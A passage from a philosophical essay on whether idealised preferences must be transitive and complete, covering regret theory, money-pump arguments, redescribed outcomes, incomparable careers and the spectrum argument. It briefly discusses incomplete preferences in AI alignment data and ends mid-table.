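In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory in which people care about both what they get and what they would have got by choosing differently. The theory distinguishes the utility of an outcome that happens to someone without their choosing it from its utility to someone who chose it. Loomes and Sugden call the difference regret when having chosen the outcome makes it worse, and rejoicing when having chosen it makes it better.

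Suppose a gambler can choose between three gambles, whose payoffs depend on which of three states comes up.

| | State 1 (40%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $24 | $5 | $5 |
| Y | $14 | $14 | $3 |
| Z | $9 | $9 | $9 |

If the utility of each payoff is its square root, a gambler who never feels regret can score each gamble by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results. This gives 3.30 for X, 3.14 for Y and 3.00 for Z. The gambler therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, and no cycle can arise because each gamble is scored separately.

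A gambler who anticipates regret compares the gambles state by state. Suppose regret grows with the square of the shortfall in utility, so that falling two units behind is four times as bad as falling one unit behind. To compare X with Y, the gambler takes the difference in utility in each state, squares it, keeps the original sign and multiplies by the state's probability. In state 1, X pays $24 and Y pays $14, which have utilities of 4.90 and 3.74. The difference is 1.16, its square is 1.34, and multiplying by the 40% probability gives 0.536. The other entries come from the same calculation.

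| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | +0.536 | −0.680 | +0.076 | −0.07 |
| Y over Z | +0.220 | +0.165 | −0.482 | −0.10 |
| X over Z | +1.442 | −0.175 | −0.175 | +1.09 |

A negative total means that the gambler prefers the second gamble, so Y ≻ X, Z ≻ Y and X ≻ Z. One large difference in payoffs decides each comparison. The gambler chooses Y over X because X might pay $5 when Y would have paid $14, Z over Y because Y might pay $3 when Z would have paid $9, and X over Z because Z might pay $9 when X would have paid $24.

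Majority voting and regret are closely related. In both cases the person prefers x to y when

Σ wᵢ φ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) > 0,

where i runs over the criteria or states, wᵢ is the weight or probability of each, uᵢ is the utility of an option on that criterion or in that state, and φ describes how the person treats a difference. If φ leaves differences as they are, the sum splits into a total for x minus a total for y, and the preferences are transitive. Majority voting replaces every difference with +1, −1 or 0. The gambler's version of regret replaces it with its square, keeping the sign.

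Majority voting ignores the size of a difference and squaring exaggerates it, so the two can lead to opposite cycles. X pays more than Y in states 1 and 3, which together have a 70% chance. Y pays more than Z with a 70% chance, and Z pays more than X with a 60% chance. Someone who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This reverses the regretful gambler's cycle, even though the two people could agree about every payoff, probability and utility.

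More information would not necessarily remove the regretful gambler's cycle, because the gambler already knows everything about the gambles except how chance will turn out. If the gambler knew that too, one gamble would be best and there would be nothing to regret. So anyone who defines idealised preferences by full information has to say whether that includes the results of future lotteries.

It is also unclear whether an exploiter could make money from this gambler. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden developed a version of the theory in which people with cyclic preferences don't trade for ever and can't be pumped into bankruptcy. The gambler could still lose a smaller amount. Suppose the gambler holds Z and faces the upfront pump, which first offers the chance to pay 30 cents to keep Z, then to swap Z for Y, and finally to swap Z for X. The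 gambler would accept X at the last offer and therefore accept Y at the second. The calculation that produced the cycle also implies that the gambler would pay up to about 31 cents to have Z rather than Y, so the gambler pays at the first offer.

But the gambler would already have turned down Y by the time of the last offer. If the gambler still regrets that, the choice between X and Z is no longer the simple comparison in the table, and the backward reasoning may fail. Whether the pump works depends on whether "X, having turned down Y" is the same option as X.

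### Describing the options more finely

A defender of transitivity can use the same idea to deny that the gambler has a cycle at all. "Z, having turned down X" brings the risk of missing out by $15, while "Z, having turned down Y" brings the risk of missing out by only $5. If these are different options, the gambler's preferences are:

- Y, having turned down X ≻ X, having turned down Y
- Z, having turned down Y ≻ Y, having turned down Z
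- X, having turned down Z ≻ Z, having turned down X

There are now six options instead of three. Each appears in only one comparison, so no chain of preferences leads back to its start.

Sometimes this reply is plainly right. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss Colin Blyth's example of bets on two-player contests. Suppose A always scores 3, B scores 2 with a 60% chance and otherwise 5, and C scores 1 with a 40% chance and otherwise 4. The higher score wins. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A sensible person bets on A against B, on B against C, and on C against A. These bets make sense together because "a bet on A" isn't a full description until we know A's opponent.

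An exploiter also can't pump this person for money. Someone who has bet on A against B won't pay to switch to C, because C isn't playing. If the exploiter offers to change the contest as well, the person may pay to bet on B against C, which has the best odds of the three bets, and will then refuse to switch again.

Regret is a less clear case, since $9 buys the same things whichever gamble the person turned down. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained about a similar defence of another axiom of decision theory. The defence treated winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without regret as different outcomes, so that, he wrote, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin (2021) quote him in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* and also object that defences of this kind save an axiom only trivially, because the axiom no longer applies to the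 choices that seemed to violate it.

The gambler's preferences illustrate their objection. Transitivity links two preferences only when they have an option in common, and no two of the three redescribed preferences share one. Of the 720 ways to rank the six options without ties, 90 fit the gambler's stated preferences. To narrow these down, we would need to know whether the gambler prefers, for instance, "Z, having turned down X" to "Z, having turned down Y". But no one can choose between those two directly, because the alternative to Z was X in one case and Y in the other. Gustafsson calls such preferences non-practical.

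Anyone with intransitive preferences could also use this defence. Mr. S. could insist that an assistant professorship taken instead of a full professorship is a different thing from the same post taken instead of an associate professorship. If options can be split this way without limit, transitivity rules out nothing. The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the same warning about decision theory in general in 1975, writing that it "becomes empty" without constraints on how to interpret outcomes. Any such constraint means that some differences between options will not count, and someone has to judge which ones.

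Redescription also fits some cycles poorly. May's candidate A is just as clever, plain and well off when compared with B as with C. A student who simply counts criteria need not care which candidate they turned down, so adding that fact to the description would misreport the student's reasons.

In an example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit, the regret is already part of the description. Someone makes $800 from shares they bought the day before, $900 from investments they haven't touched for months, or $1,000 from a stock the day after selling half their holding. They may prefer the first to the second because they enjoy having just bought the shares, and the second to the third because they would regret having just sold. But they may still prefer the third to the first, because the extra $200 makes up for the regret. The three descriptions stay the same in every comparison, so mentioning the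 regret again doesn't remove the cycle.

### Who decides which differences count

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription, called individuation by justifiers, which treats two outcomes as different only when something about them "makes it rational" to prefer one to the other. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, individuation by rational indifference, which treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Under Gustafsson's rule, a difference counts even if it doesn't justify a preference, as long as it wouldn't be irrational to care about it. The two rules will usually agree in practice, but both depend on a prior view of what it is rational to care about.

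Gustafsson applies his rule to someone deciding between staying at home, going to Rome and going mountaineering. This person prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson treats "home" as two different options, "home, without being a coward" and "home, as a coward". He distinguishes them by cowardice, rather than by which trip was the alternative, because he thinks cowardice is the difference that a rational person may care about.

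Someone could face a choice between mountaineering and staying home without cowardice. If they would still choose mountaineering, they prefer home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice. Gustafsson's money pump works on that cycle. Under his rule, the person may draw a distinction but must then apply it in other comparisons.

On Gustafsson's approach, the gambler's feeling of regret can be part of a final outcome, because the gambler cares about it. But Gustafsson also argues that rationality requires indifference between an option and the same option "when you could have kept" something better. By the same reasoning, rationality doesn't allow the gambler to care about the missed chance itself.

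One could try to tell these apart by keeping the result secret. Z pays $9 in every state, so a gambler who takes Z and never learns which state came up will never know whether X would have paid $24. If the gambler dislikes only the pain of finding out, Z should now look more attractive. If Z looks no better than before, the gambler cares about the missed chance itself, and Gustafsson's rule would not count this as a difference between options. But many people care about missed chances as well as the pain of learning about them, and this isn't obviously irrational. Economists disagree even about whether it is rational to act on the feeling, although Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, treat avoiding regret as a motive that could lead someone to violate transitivity intentionally.

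The economist Amartya Sen thought the problem was not limited to transitivity. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as their objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a guest who can have a small or a medium piece of cake takes the small one. When there is also a large piece, the guest takes the medium one. No ranking of the three pieces, even a cyclic one, can explain both choices, because the guest picks small over medium in one case and medium over small in the other. The choices make sense once we know that the guest is politely leaving the largest piece for someone else, and so takes the second-largest piece both times.

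In another of Sen's examples, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays away, because they have learned something about the acquaintance from the longer menu.

Idealising people by giving them full information removes the dependence on the menu in the second example but not in the first. If the second person had known about the cocaine from the start, they would have learned nothing new from the offer, and so would have had no new reason to stay away. In the first example, the guest already knows everything relevant about the cake. To insist on a fixed ranking of the three pieces, we would have to say that the guest shouldn't care about being polite.

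The guest seems consistent under Broome's rule, since politeness is a good reason to treat the largest piece differently. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that "makes it rational" could mean two things. It could mean only that the guest's choices fit together if we assume a wish to be polite. Or it could mean that being polite was justified in the circumstances, in which case we may have to ask what justifies politeness as an institution. They think decision theory is mostly concerned with the first meaning. The more we rely on the second, the more our own values affect whether we judge the guest consistent.

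James Dreier raised a different objection to Broome's rule. The guest may have chosen carelessly rather than out of politeness. A polite guest could have made the same choices, but this doesn't show that the actual guest was rational. An alternative rule, which Lara Buchak draws from Dreier's work, treats outcomes as different if and only if the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best available rule, though it can be hard to apply. A theorist can ask a guest about cake, but a gambler may not understand the theorist's description of the outcomes, let alone agree with it. When asking isn't practical, Baccelli and Mongin would let the theorist infer the preference from the choices it would explain.

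They don't think any such rule is enough. They ask whether a redescription can become part of a worked-out theory, and conclude that in Sen's examples it can, but that the consistency condition still holds only trivially. Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function. This moves the problem to the choice of constraints, because someone still has to decide what a person's utility may depend on.

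### A traveller around San Francisco Bay

A stock illustration of the money pump is a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time and money on taxis. But the journeys make sense if the traveller lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose, as might be the case. San Francisco on Monday morning and San Francisco on Saturday are different options under Broome's rule, Gustafsson's rule and the rule based on actual preferences. A traveller who pays to return to San Francisco on Monday couldn't have had the same thing for free by staying there, because staying would have meant giving up an evening at home or a weekend away.

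Now suppose the traveller has no job to go to and just likes a change of scene. Being in San Francisco after a day in San Jose is then different from being there after a week in San Francisco, and the traveller pays the fares for the sake of variety. Most people would find this taste reasonable, so Broome's and Gustafsson's rules would probably allow it. They might not allow a traveller to treat two visits to San Francisco as different just because the taxis had different number plates. The rule based on actual preferences would allow even that, as long as the traveller did care about the plates.

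A third traveller might have all three preferences at once and not care about the time, variety, or anything else that differs between the visits. Under the rule based on actual preferences, this traveller has a genuine cycle. Broome's rule may be too generous here, as Dreier complained. It distinguishes between the visits because a taste for variety would justify doing so, even though this traveller has no such taste.

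An observer who saw only the journeys might not be able to tell these travellers apart. To know whether one of them has a cycle, we need to know what they care about. (Whether they would like to be less restless is a further question, about their preferences over their own preferences.)

Transitivity contains no value judgement when it is stated as a condition on the letters A, B and C, but deciding what the letters stand for requires one. If we use Broome's or Gustafsson's rule, the claim that someone's idealised preferences must be transitive includes a view about which concerns are reasonable. Almost everyone would accept that view for the commuter or the polite guest, but it is much more contentious for a gambler who minds having missed a chance, even without feeling any regret.

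The rule based on actual preferences is the better starting point for specifying what someone values. If an outsider declares that a concern can't distinguish two options, but the person would still care about it on informed reflection, the outsider has distorted the record of that person's values. We could therefore adapt the rule to idealised values by treating two options as different when, and only when, the person would care about the difference after informed reflection.

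This makes transitivity a weaker requirement, because people can satisfy it by caring about more things, but it still rules out some preferences. If Mr. S. cares only about rank and salary, he can't escape his cycle by mentioning which contract he turned down. The same is true of any of May's 17 students who cared only about intelligence, looks and wealth.

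## Options a person cannot rank

An observer can also make someone look intransitive by recording a missing preference as a tie. The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose a graduate knows what both lives would be like and prefers neither. The law firm then offers $1,000 more a year. The graduate prefers the better-paid law career to the original one, since it is the same life with more money. But $1,000 doesn't settle whether to be a lawyer or a musician, so they still don't prefer law to music.

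The graduate prefers the better-paid law career, L+, to the original one, L (L+ ≻ L), but has no preference between the music career, M, and either law career. If the observer records "no preference" as indifference, so that L ∼ M, transitivity requires L+ ≻ M, which the graduate denies. The violation comes from L ∼ M, a judgement the graduate never made. If the observer leaves music unranked, the graduate's preferences satisfy transitivity, because there is no second preference to combine with L+ ≻ L.

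### An argument that works in both directions

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and usually use it against completeness. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974 with a woman who can't choose between her virtue and $1,000, and still can't when the offer rises to $1,500. Ruth Chang, its best-known defender, compares careers in law and philosophy. The argument's premises are that someone could rationally have attitudes like the graduate's and that rational preferences are transitive, so the graduate isn't indifferent between L and M. Since they prefer neither, their preferences are incomplete.

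Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, points out that one can just as easily run the argument in reverse. If we assume completeness instead, the graduate must be indifferent between L and M, and transitivity fails. The case shows only that anyone with these attitudes violates one condition or the other. Raleigh also mentions an experiment by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that most people would violate transitivity in such cases. Donald Regan would reject the example itself, because he thinks a fully rational person would say only that they were uncertain how the careers compared.

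Raleigh is right about the logic, but we can find out what the graduate thinks before choosing an axiom. The raise works like the penny charged for the apple. It would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent, but it doesn't settle it for the graduate, who therefore has a gap. Raz treated this insensitivity to an improvement as a mark of incommensurability. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste, however, is indifferent between neighbouring cups. Recording these indifferences as gaps would make the drinker's recorded preferences transitive but inaccurate.

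The small change needn't be an improvement. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) describe a music lover who has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between Dylan's first and second concerts, but she prefers the second to the opera because of one song. If her preferences are transitive, she can't be indifferent between the opera and the first concert, so she has a preferential gap between them.

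Van Hees and colleagues also show that a condition called Suzumura consistency is enough to prove that such a person has a gap somewhere, but not always enough to locate it. The condition requires that a chain of weak preferences never lead back to its start if any of them is strict. This is equivalent to transitivity when preferences are complete, but weaker when they are incomplete.

### What the gap might be

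Raz thinks careers like these are incomparable in value, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Chang thinks they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

Chang's main argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than an imaginary, talentless sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can then improve the sculptor in small steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no step that small could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. The argument is weak because it resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, yet removing enough grains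 does.

John Broome attributes the hard cases to vagueness. On his view, "better than" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. We could make "better" more precise in several ways, each of which would give an answer, but its ordinary meaning doesn't determine which to use. This differs from uncertainty, where there is an answer but the graduate doesn't know it.

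Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations in terms of which preferences are permissible. One career is better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two are equally good if people ought to be indifferent between them. Law and music are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. They are incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them.

On Rabinowicz's account, two equally well-informed graduates could have opposite preferences without either being mistaken. Each could also have a complete ranking, so parity between the careers doesn't imply a gap in anyone's ranking. If we idealised people by keeping only the preferences that everyone ought to have, we would discard a graduate's preference for being a musician.

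### Several utility functions

A single utility function can't represent preferences with gaps, but a set of functions can, with X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in the set. The person strictly prefers X to Y if every function gives X at least as high a value as Y and at least one gives X a higher value. If one function gives X a higher value and another gives Y a higher value, the person cannot rank the two.

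Suppose the graduate scores law 8 for income and 4 for fulfilment, and music 3 for income and 9 for fulfilment. The raise increases law's income score to 8.5. The graduate has no settled view about how much income should count, but any weight from 40% to 60% seems reasonable, with fulfilment making up the rest.

| | Income counts 40% | Income counts 50% | Income counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (L) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
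| Better-paid law (L+) | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| Music (M) | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

L+ beats L at every weight, so the graduate prefers it. Music ranks above both law careers when income counts for 40% and below both when it counts for 60%, so the graduate can't rank it against either. If a raise lifted law's income score above 10.5, law would beat music at every weight in the range, and the graduate would prefer it.

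Someone who wanted a single ranking might choose a weight of 50%. Law and music tie at that weight, so the small raise puts law ahead. The graduate would then seem to prefer L+ to M, which they denied.

Preferences that come from a set of utility functions in this way are always transitive. If every function scores X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function scores X at least as high as Z.

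The converse is also true, as long as the person weakly prefers each option to itself. For each option Z, let a function assign 1 to every option the person weakly prefers to Z and 0 to the rest. If X ≽ Y, transitivity ensures that every function assigning 1 to Y also assigns 1 to X. If X ≽ Y is false, the function for Y assigns 1 to Y and 0 to X. So X ≽ Y holds exactly when every function gives X at least as high a value as Y. Transitive preferences can therefore be represented by several functions even if they are incomplete, but representing them with a single function requires completeness.

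### Can someone exploit a gap?

The upfront money pump fails against a candidate who prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A and C, because this candidate, like the one with a tie, may refuse the last offer. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity therefore fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. He thinks the argument succeeds if rational preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which complete set of preferences the person has. Each way of settling which set they have would give complete preferences, and the pump applies to any that are intransitive.

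Gustafsson therefore needs a separate argument for completeness to defend transitivity in full, and he gives one in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The simplest attempt starts with the graduate in the better-paid law career. An exploiter offers to swap L+ for M, and then M for L. Neither swap goes against the graduate's preferences, but making both leaves them with a worse version of the career they had. This scheme is unreliable because the graduate may stop at M.

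Gustafsson argues that even so, the graduate shouldn't make the first swap. Making both swaps would be irrational, so at least one of them must be. It can't be the swap of M for L, because by then L+ is no longer available and the graduate has no preference between M and L. The irrational swap must therefore be L+ for M. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later, so this swap is irrational even for someone who would stop at M.

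This supports a rule of precaution under which a person keeps an option if giving it up might leave them with a worse version of it and can't get them anything they prefer. Gustafsson then builds a pump that exploits people who follow the rule. The graduate starts with L, knows all four offers in advance and gets the next offer only by refusing the current one. The payments are too small to make the graduate prefer law to music or music to law.

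| Offer | If they accept, they end with | If they refuse, they may end with | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep law | Law, less $20 | Law, less $40, or music | accept |
| 2. Pay $40 to keep law | Law, less $40 | Music | either |
| 3. Swap law for music | Music | Law, or music, less $20 | accept |
| 4. Swap law for music and pay $20 | Music, less $20 | Law | either |

At the fourth offer the graduate has no preference and might accept or refuse. They would therefore accept the third offer, because refusing it could leave them with music less $20 and couldn't get them anything they prefer to music. The second offer is then a choice between law less $40 and music, and again they might accept or refuse. They would accept the first offer, because refusing it could leave them with law less $40 and couldn't get them anything they prefer to law less $20. They therefore pay $20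 for a law career they could have kept for nothing by refusing all four offers.

Rabinowicz disputes that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Suppose the graduate is undecided between a ranking with music at the top and one with music at the bottom. Giving up L+ for M makes sense on the first ranking, and giving up M for L makes sense on the second, but both rankings put L+ above L. Each choice could then be permissible even though the series is not. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the series is no use to the graduate if it never rules out a choice at the time she faces it.

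*there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main reply to the pump. It objects that the argument depends on a substantive and probably false assumption, that only what lies ahead matters. Suppose the graduate's policy is never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After refusing to pay $20 to keep law, they will also refuse to pay $40. They can then take music or keep law, paying nothing in either case, because if they turn music down, the policy rules out paying $20 for it later.

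In a comment on the forum, Gustafsson answers that an option the person could have chosen earlier gives them no reason to rule out anything now. This repeats the dispute about Mr. S.'s resolve, but Gustafsson's position is harder to defend here. Mr. S. has to act against a preference to keep his contract for free, whereas the graduate can follow their policy without acting against any. When they have no preference, they need some other way to choose, and a policy that prevents needless losses seems a good one.

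There is also an argument that gaps will disappear. According to *why not subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, systems with incomplete preferences tend to commit themselves in advance in ways that complete those preferences. Suppose the graduate has L and refuses any swap that one of their utility functions counts as a loss. They will refuse to swap L for M, and so will miss a later chance to swap M for L+. Committing in advance to such swaps would avoid this. But a reply to the post points out that refusing every such swap is only one possible rule, and a short-sighted one. A graduate who looks ahead can take M in order to get L+ without ever deciding whether they prefer M to L. And if they do commit to music, that doesn't show that they preferred it all along.

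### When people have to choose

Many surveys and experiments don't let people say they have no preference. Their answers may then reverse depending on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) interprets such reversals as a sign that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies this point to the data that developers use to align language models. People compare pairs of answers from a model and usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone with two utility functions chooses by combining them with a weight that varies slightly from one question to the next.

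Suppose that each time the graduate answers, the weight on income is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. Given their scores, they will always choose L+ over L, choose L over M half the time, and choose M over L+ about 38% of the time. Their three answers will therefore form a cycle (L over M, M over L+, and L+ over L) about 19% of the time. Yet their preferences contain no cycle, and each answer is right under some weighting they consider reasonable.

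Benavoli and colleagues show that a rational person forced to choose between options they cannot rank looks like someone with a single utility function who makes mistakes, especially when the options involve a trade-off. This matters in their model of a robot that learns what a person wants and can act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. If the person seems to make mistakes and the robot is certain about what they want, leaving the decision to them is never its best option. This problem goes away when people can say that two options are incomparable, because a rational person then no longer looks prone to error. Even when the data come from forced choices, a robot that allows for uncertainty about what the person wants may leave the decision to them.

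Researchers can collect better data by letting people select both options. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, a simulated person could do this when neither option was better on both utility functions. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered the two functions, apart from rescalings that would not change any choice.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which people could choose several options from each menu and faced a penalty for inconsistency. In an earlier design, Bouacida paid people a fixed amount for every extra option they chose, which might lead someone to hide a slight preference. If the graduate chose both law and music, an experimenter couldn't tell from that alone whether the graduate was indifferent between them or unable to rank them. A follow-up question about the $1,000 raise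 would help distinguish the two.

### Transitivity without a full ranking

Given that L+ ≻ L, a full ranking of the graduate's options could put music above both law careers, level with L+, between the two, level with L, or below both. Each of these five rankings adds two judgements that the graduate doesn't make, one comparing M with L and one comparing M with L+. If the graduate would still reject those judgements after informed reflection, every full ranking distorts their values. A transitive record that leaves M unranked against L and L+ adds no judgements.

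Gustafsson answers the worry that nobody could have an opinion about every pair of options by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This helps with pairs the graduate has never considered, but not with law and music, which the graduate has already compared without arriving at a ranking.

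Under transitivity, a candidate who prefers A to B and B to C but can't rank A and C must either come to prefer A to C or give up one of their other preferences. They have a good reason to prefer A. If they took C and could then pay a little for B and a little more for A, their preferences would lead them to pay twice for something they could have had free. Most would probably accept A ≻ C after noticing this. If one did not, we could require only Suzumura consistency, which allows this gap but still rules out Mr. S.'s cycle. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for that condition don't assume completeness, but they still rely on either his claim that a small cost breaks a tie or his dominance principle.

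If an idealisation leaves gaps, the person's preferences may not pick out a single best option. Among L, L+ and M, the graduate's preferences rule out only L. Anyone acting for the graduate would have to ask them or find some other acceptable way to choose between L+ and M. That is inconvenient, but the graduate faces the same difficulty. Requiring transitivity alone therefore distorts people's values less than requiring a full ranking, and an idealisation should fill a gap only if the person would form a preference on informed reflection.

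## Whether "better than" is itself transitive

One argument for transitive idealised preferences doesn't require imagining anyone like the dean. If betterness is transitive, and a fully informed person always prefers the better of two options, then that person's preferences will be transitive wherever one option is better than another. Almost every philosopher who discusses the first assumption accepts it. But since the 1980s Larry Temkin, later joined by Stuart Rachels, has argued that A may be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

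### From agony to a hangnail

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) starts with two questions he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly less intense pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether it would be better to live a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the victim later forgets and which does no lasting damage, or one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that more than 95% of people prefer the shorter pain, and that a similar share prefer the extra bite a month to the torture, however long the lives last.

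Rachels devised a series that brings these two answers into conflict. Nebel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2018) gives a version with 26 experiences, labelled A to Z. A is a year of excruciating agony, and each later experience is slightly less intense than the one before it but lasts twice as long. By Z the pain is no worse than a hangnail, but it lasts 2²⁵ years, or about 34 million.

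The argument has four premises:

- a slightly less intense pain is worse if it lasts much longer;
- a finite number of such steps leads from agony to mild discomfort;
- mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is better than a year of agony;
- betterness is transitive.

If every step makes things worse, A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z. Transitivity then implies that A is better than Z. But hardly anyone would choose a year of agony (A) over a hangnail (Z), so Z seems better than A. The cycle consists of 25 judgements about neighbouring pains (the step judgements) and one judgement about A and Z (the end judgement).

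No single scale of badness can fit all 26. Suppose the intensity falls by about 17% at each step, from 100 in A to 1 in Z. The table below scores some of the pains in two ways. The first multiplies intensity by years. The second multiplies intensity by years ÷ (years + 1), so each extra year adds less badness than the one before, and the total never exceeds the intensity.

| | A | B | C | D | Z |
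|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 34 million |
| Intensity | 100 | 83.2 | 69.2 | 57.5 | 1 |
| Badness, unlimited | 100 | 166 | 277 | 460 | 34 million |
| Badness, limited | 50 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 51.1 | 1 |

On the unlimited scale every step makes things worse, but Z is more than 300,000 times as bad as A. On the limited scale Z is much better than A, but things already start to improve at C. Any other scale would also have to contradict at least one of the judgements, because a number can't rise 25 times and end up lower than it started.

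Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of wellbeing, accept the unlimited scale and reject the end judgement. Temkin finds this incredible, because it would mean that giving enough people one lick of a lollipop each could make up for an innocent person's years of unbearable agony. He used to conclude that betterness isn't transitive. He now thinks only that one of the premises must be false, but can't bring himself to reject any of them.

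The argument doesn't depend on lives that last millions of years. Handfield's *Rational Choice and the Transitivity of Betterness* (2014) uses a less far-fetched series of twelve experiences, from a month of torture through food poisoning, flu and a migraine to a mosquito bite. Kraut, in a review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, describes a series that spreads the harm over more people instead of more years. It begins with ten people who are severely depressed six days a week. Each step makes the depression slightly milder but affects many more people, until a vast population feels "pretty down" once a month.

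### The self-torturer and the Mere Addition Paradox

*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a similar pattern in preferences. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try different settings before the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, so he seems to have a good reason to advance every week. Yet at 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

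He can't blame his cycle on ignorance, since he can try every setting before deciding. But Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same. Suppose he keeps a record of how he feels at each one. If setting 0 is painless and every setting has the same record as the one before, setting 1,000 must be painless too. It isn't, so the record has to change somewhere. For instance, he might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. He may not notice the difference when he switches between the two, but he can still ask whether the extra discomfort is worth $10,000.

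The philosopher Erik Carlson revised the puzzle so that each step may hurt slightly more, but the money always seems worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that anyone who reasons this way ignores the difference in pain because it is small, a shortcut that also produces cycles in laboratory experiments. If the man instead put a price on the pain, the total for the whole dial would be more than $10 million, an average of more than $10,000 per step, so he would do better to stop at some setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore believe that rational people would revise their preferences once they saw this.

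Their diagnosis fits the spectrum argument less well. Someone who thinks A is better than B can take full account of the small difference in intensity and still think that a second year of near-agony outweighs it.

Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox compares three populations. In A, a billion people all have a wellbeing of 100. A+ adds another billion people at 40 without affecting the first billion. In B, the same two billion people are all at 80. B seems better than A+, because it has more total wellbeing and shares it equally. A seems better than B, because everyone in it has a better life. And A+ seems at least as good as A, because the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else is worse off. But if A+ is at least as good as A, and A is better than B, transitivity requires A+ to be better than B, which contradicts the first judgment.

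These judgements aren't yet a strict cycle, because A+ might be exactly as good as A. Handfield (2016), in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, notes that Temkin thinks A+ could be strictly better in some versions, which would complete the cycle. Other people find A and A+ impossible to rank. Like the candidate with a gap, they violate transitivity without forming a cycle.

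### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin traces these conflicts to two ways of thinking about value. On the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome itself. If we can represent each outcome's goodness with a number, betterness is transitive because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. On the essentially comparative view, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, depend on what we compare the outcome with. When we compare A with B, it seems right to weigh intensity against duration. When we compare A with Z, the relevant factor seems to be that agony would ruin part of someone's life and a hangnail would not. If different factors are relevant to different pairs, we have no reason to expect betterness to be transitive.

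For example, some philosophers think that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They also think that an outcome can't be better or worse for a person who wouldn't exist in the alternative. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz (2023) applies both claims to three worlds. The numbers give each person's wellbeing.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
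| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

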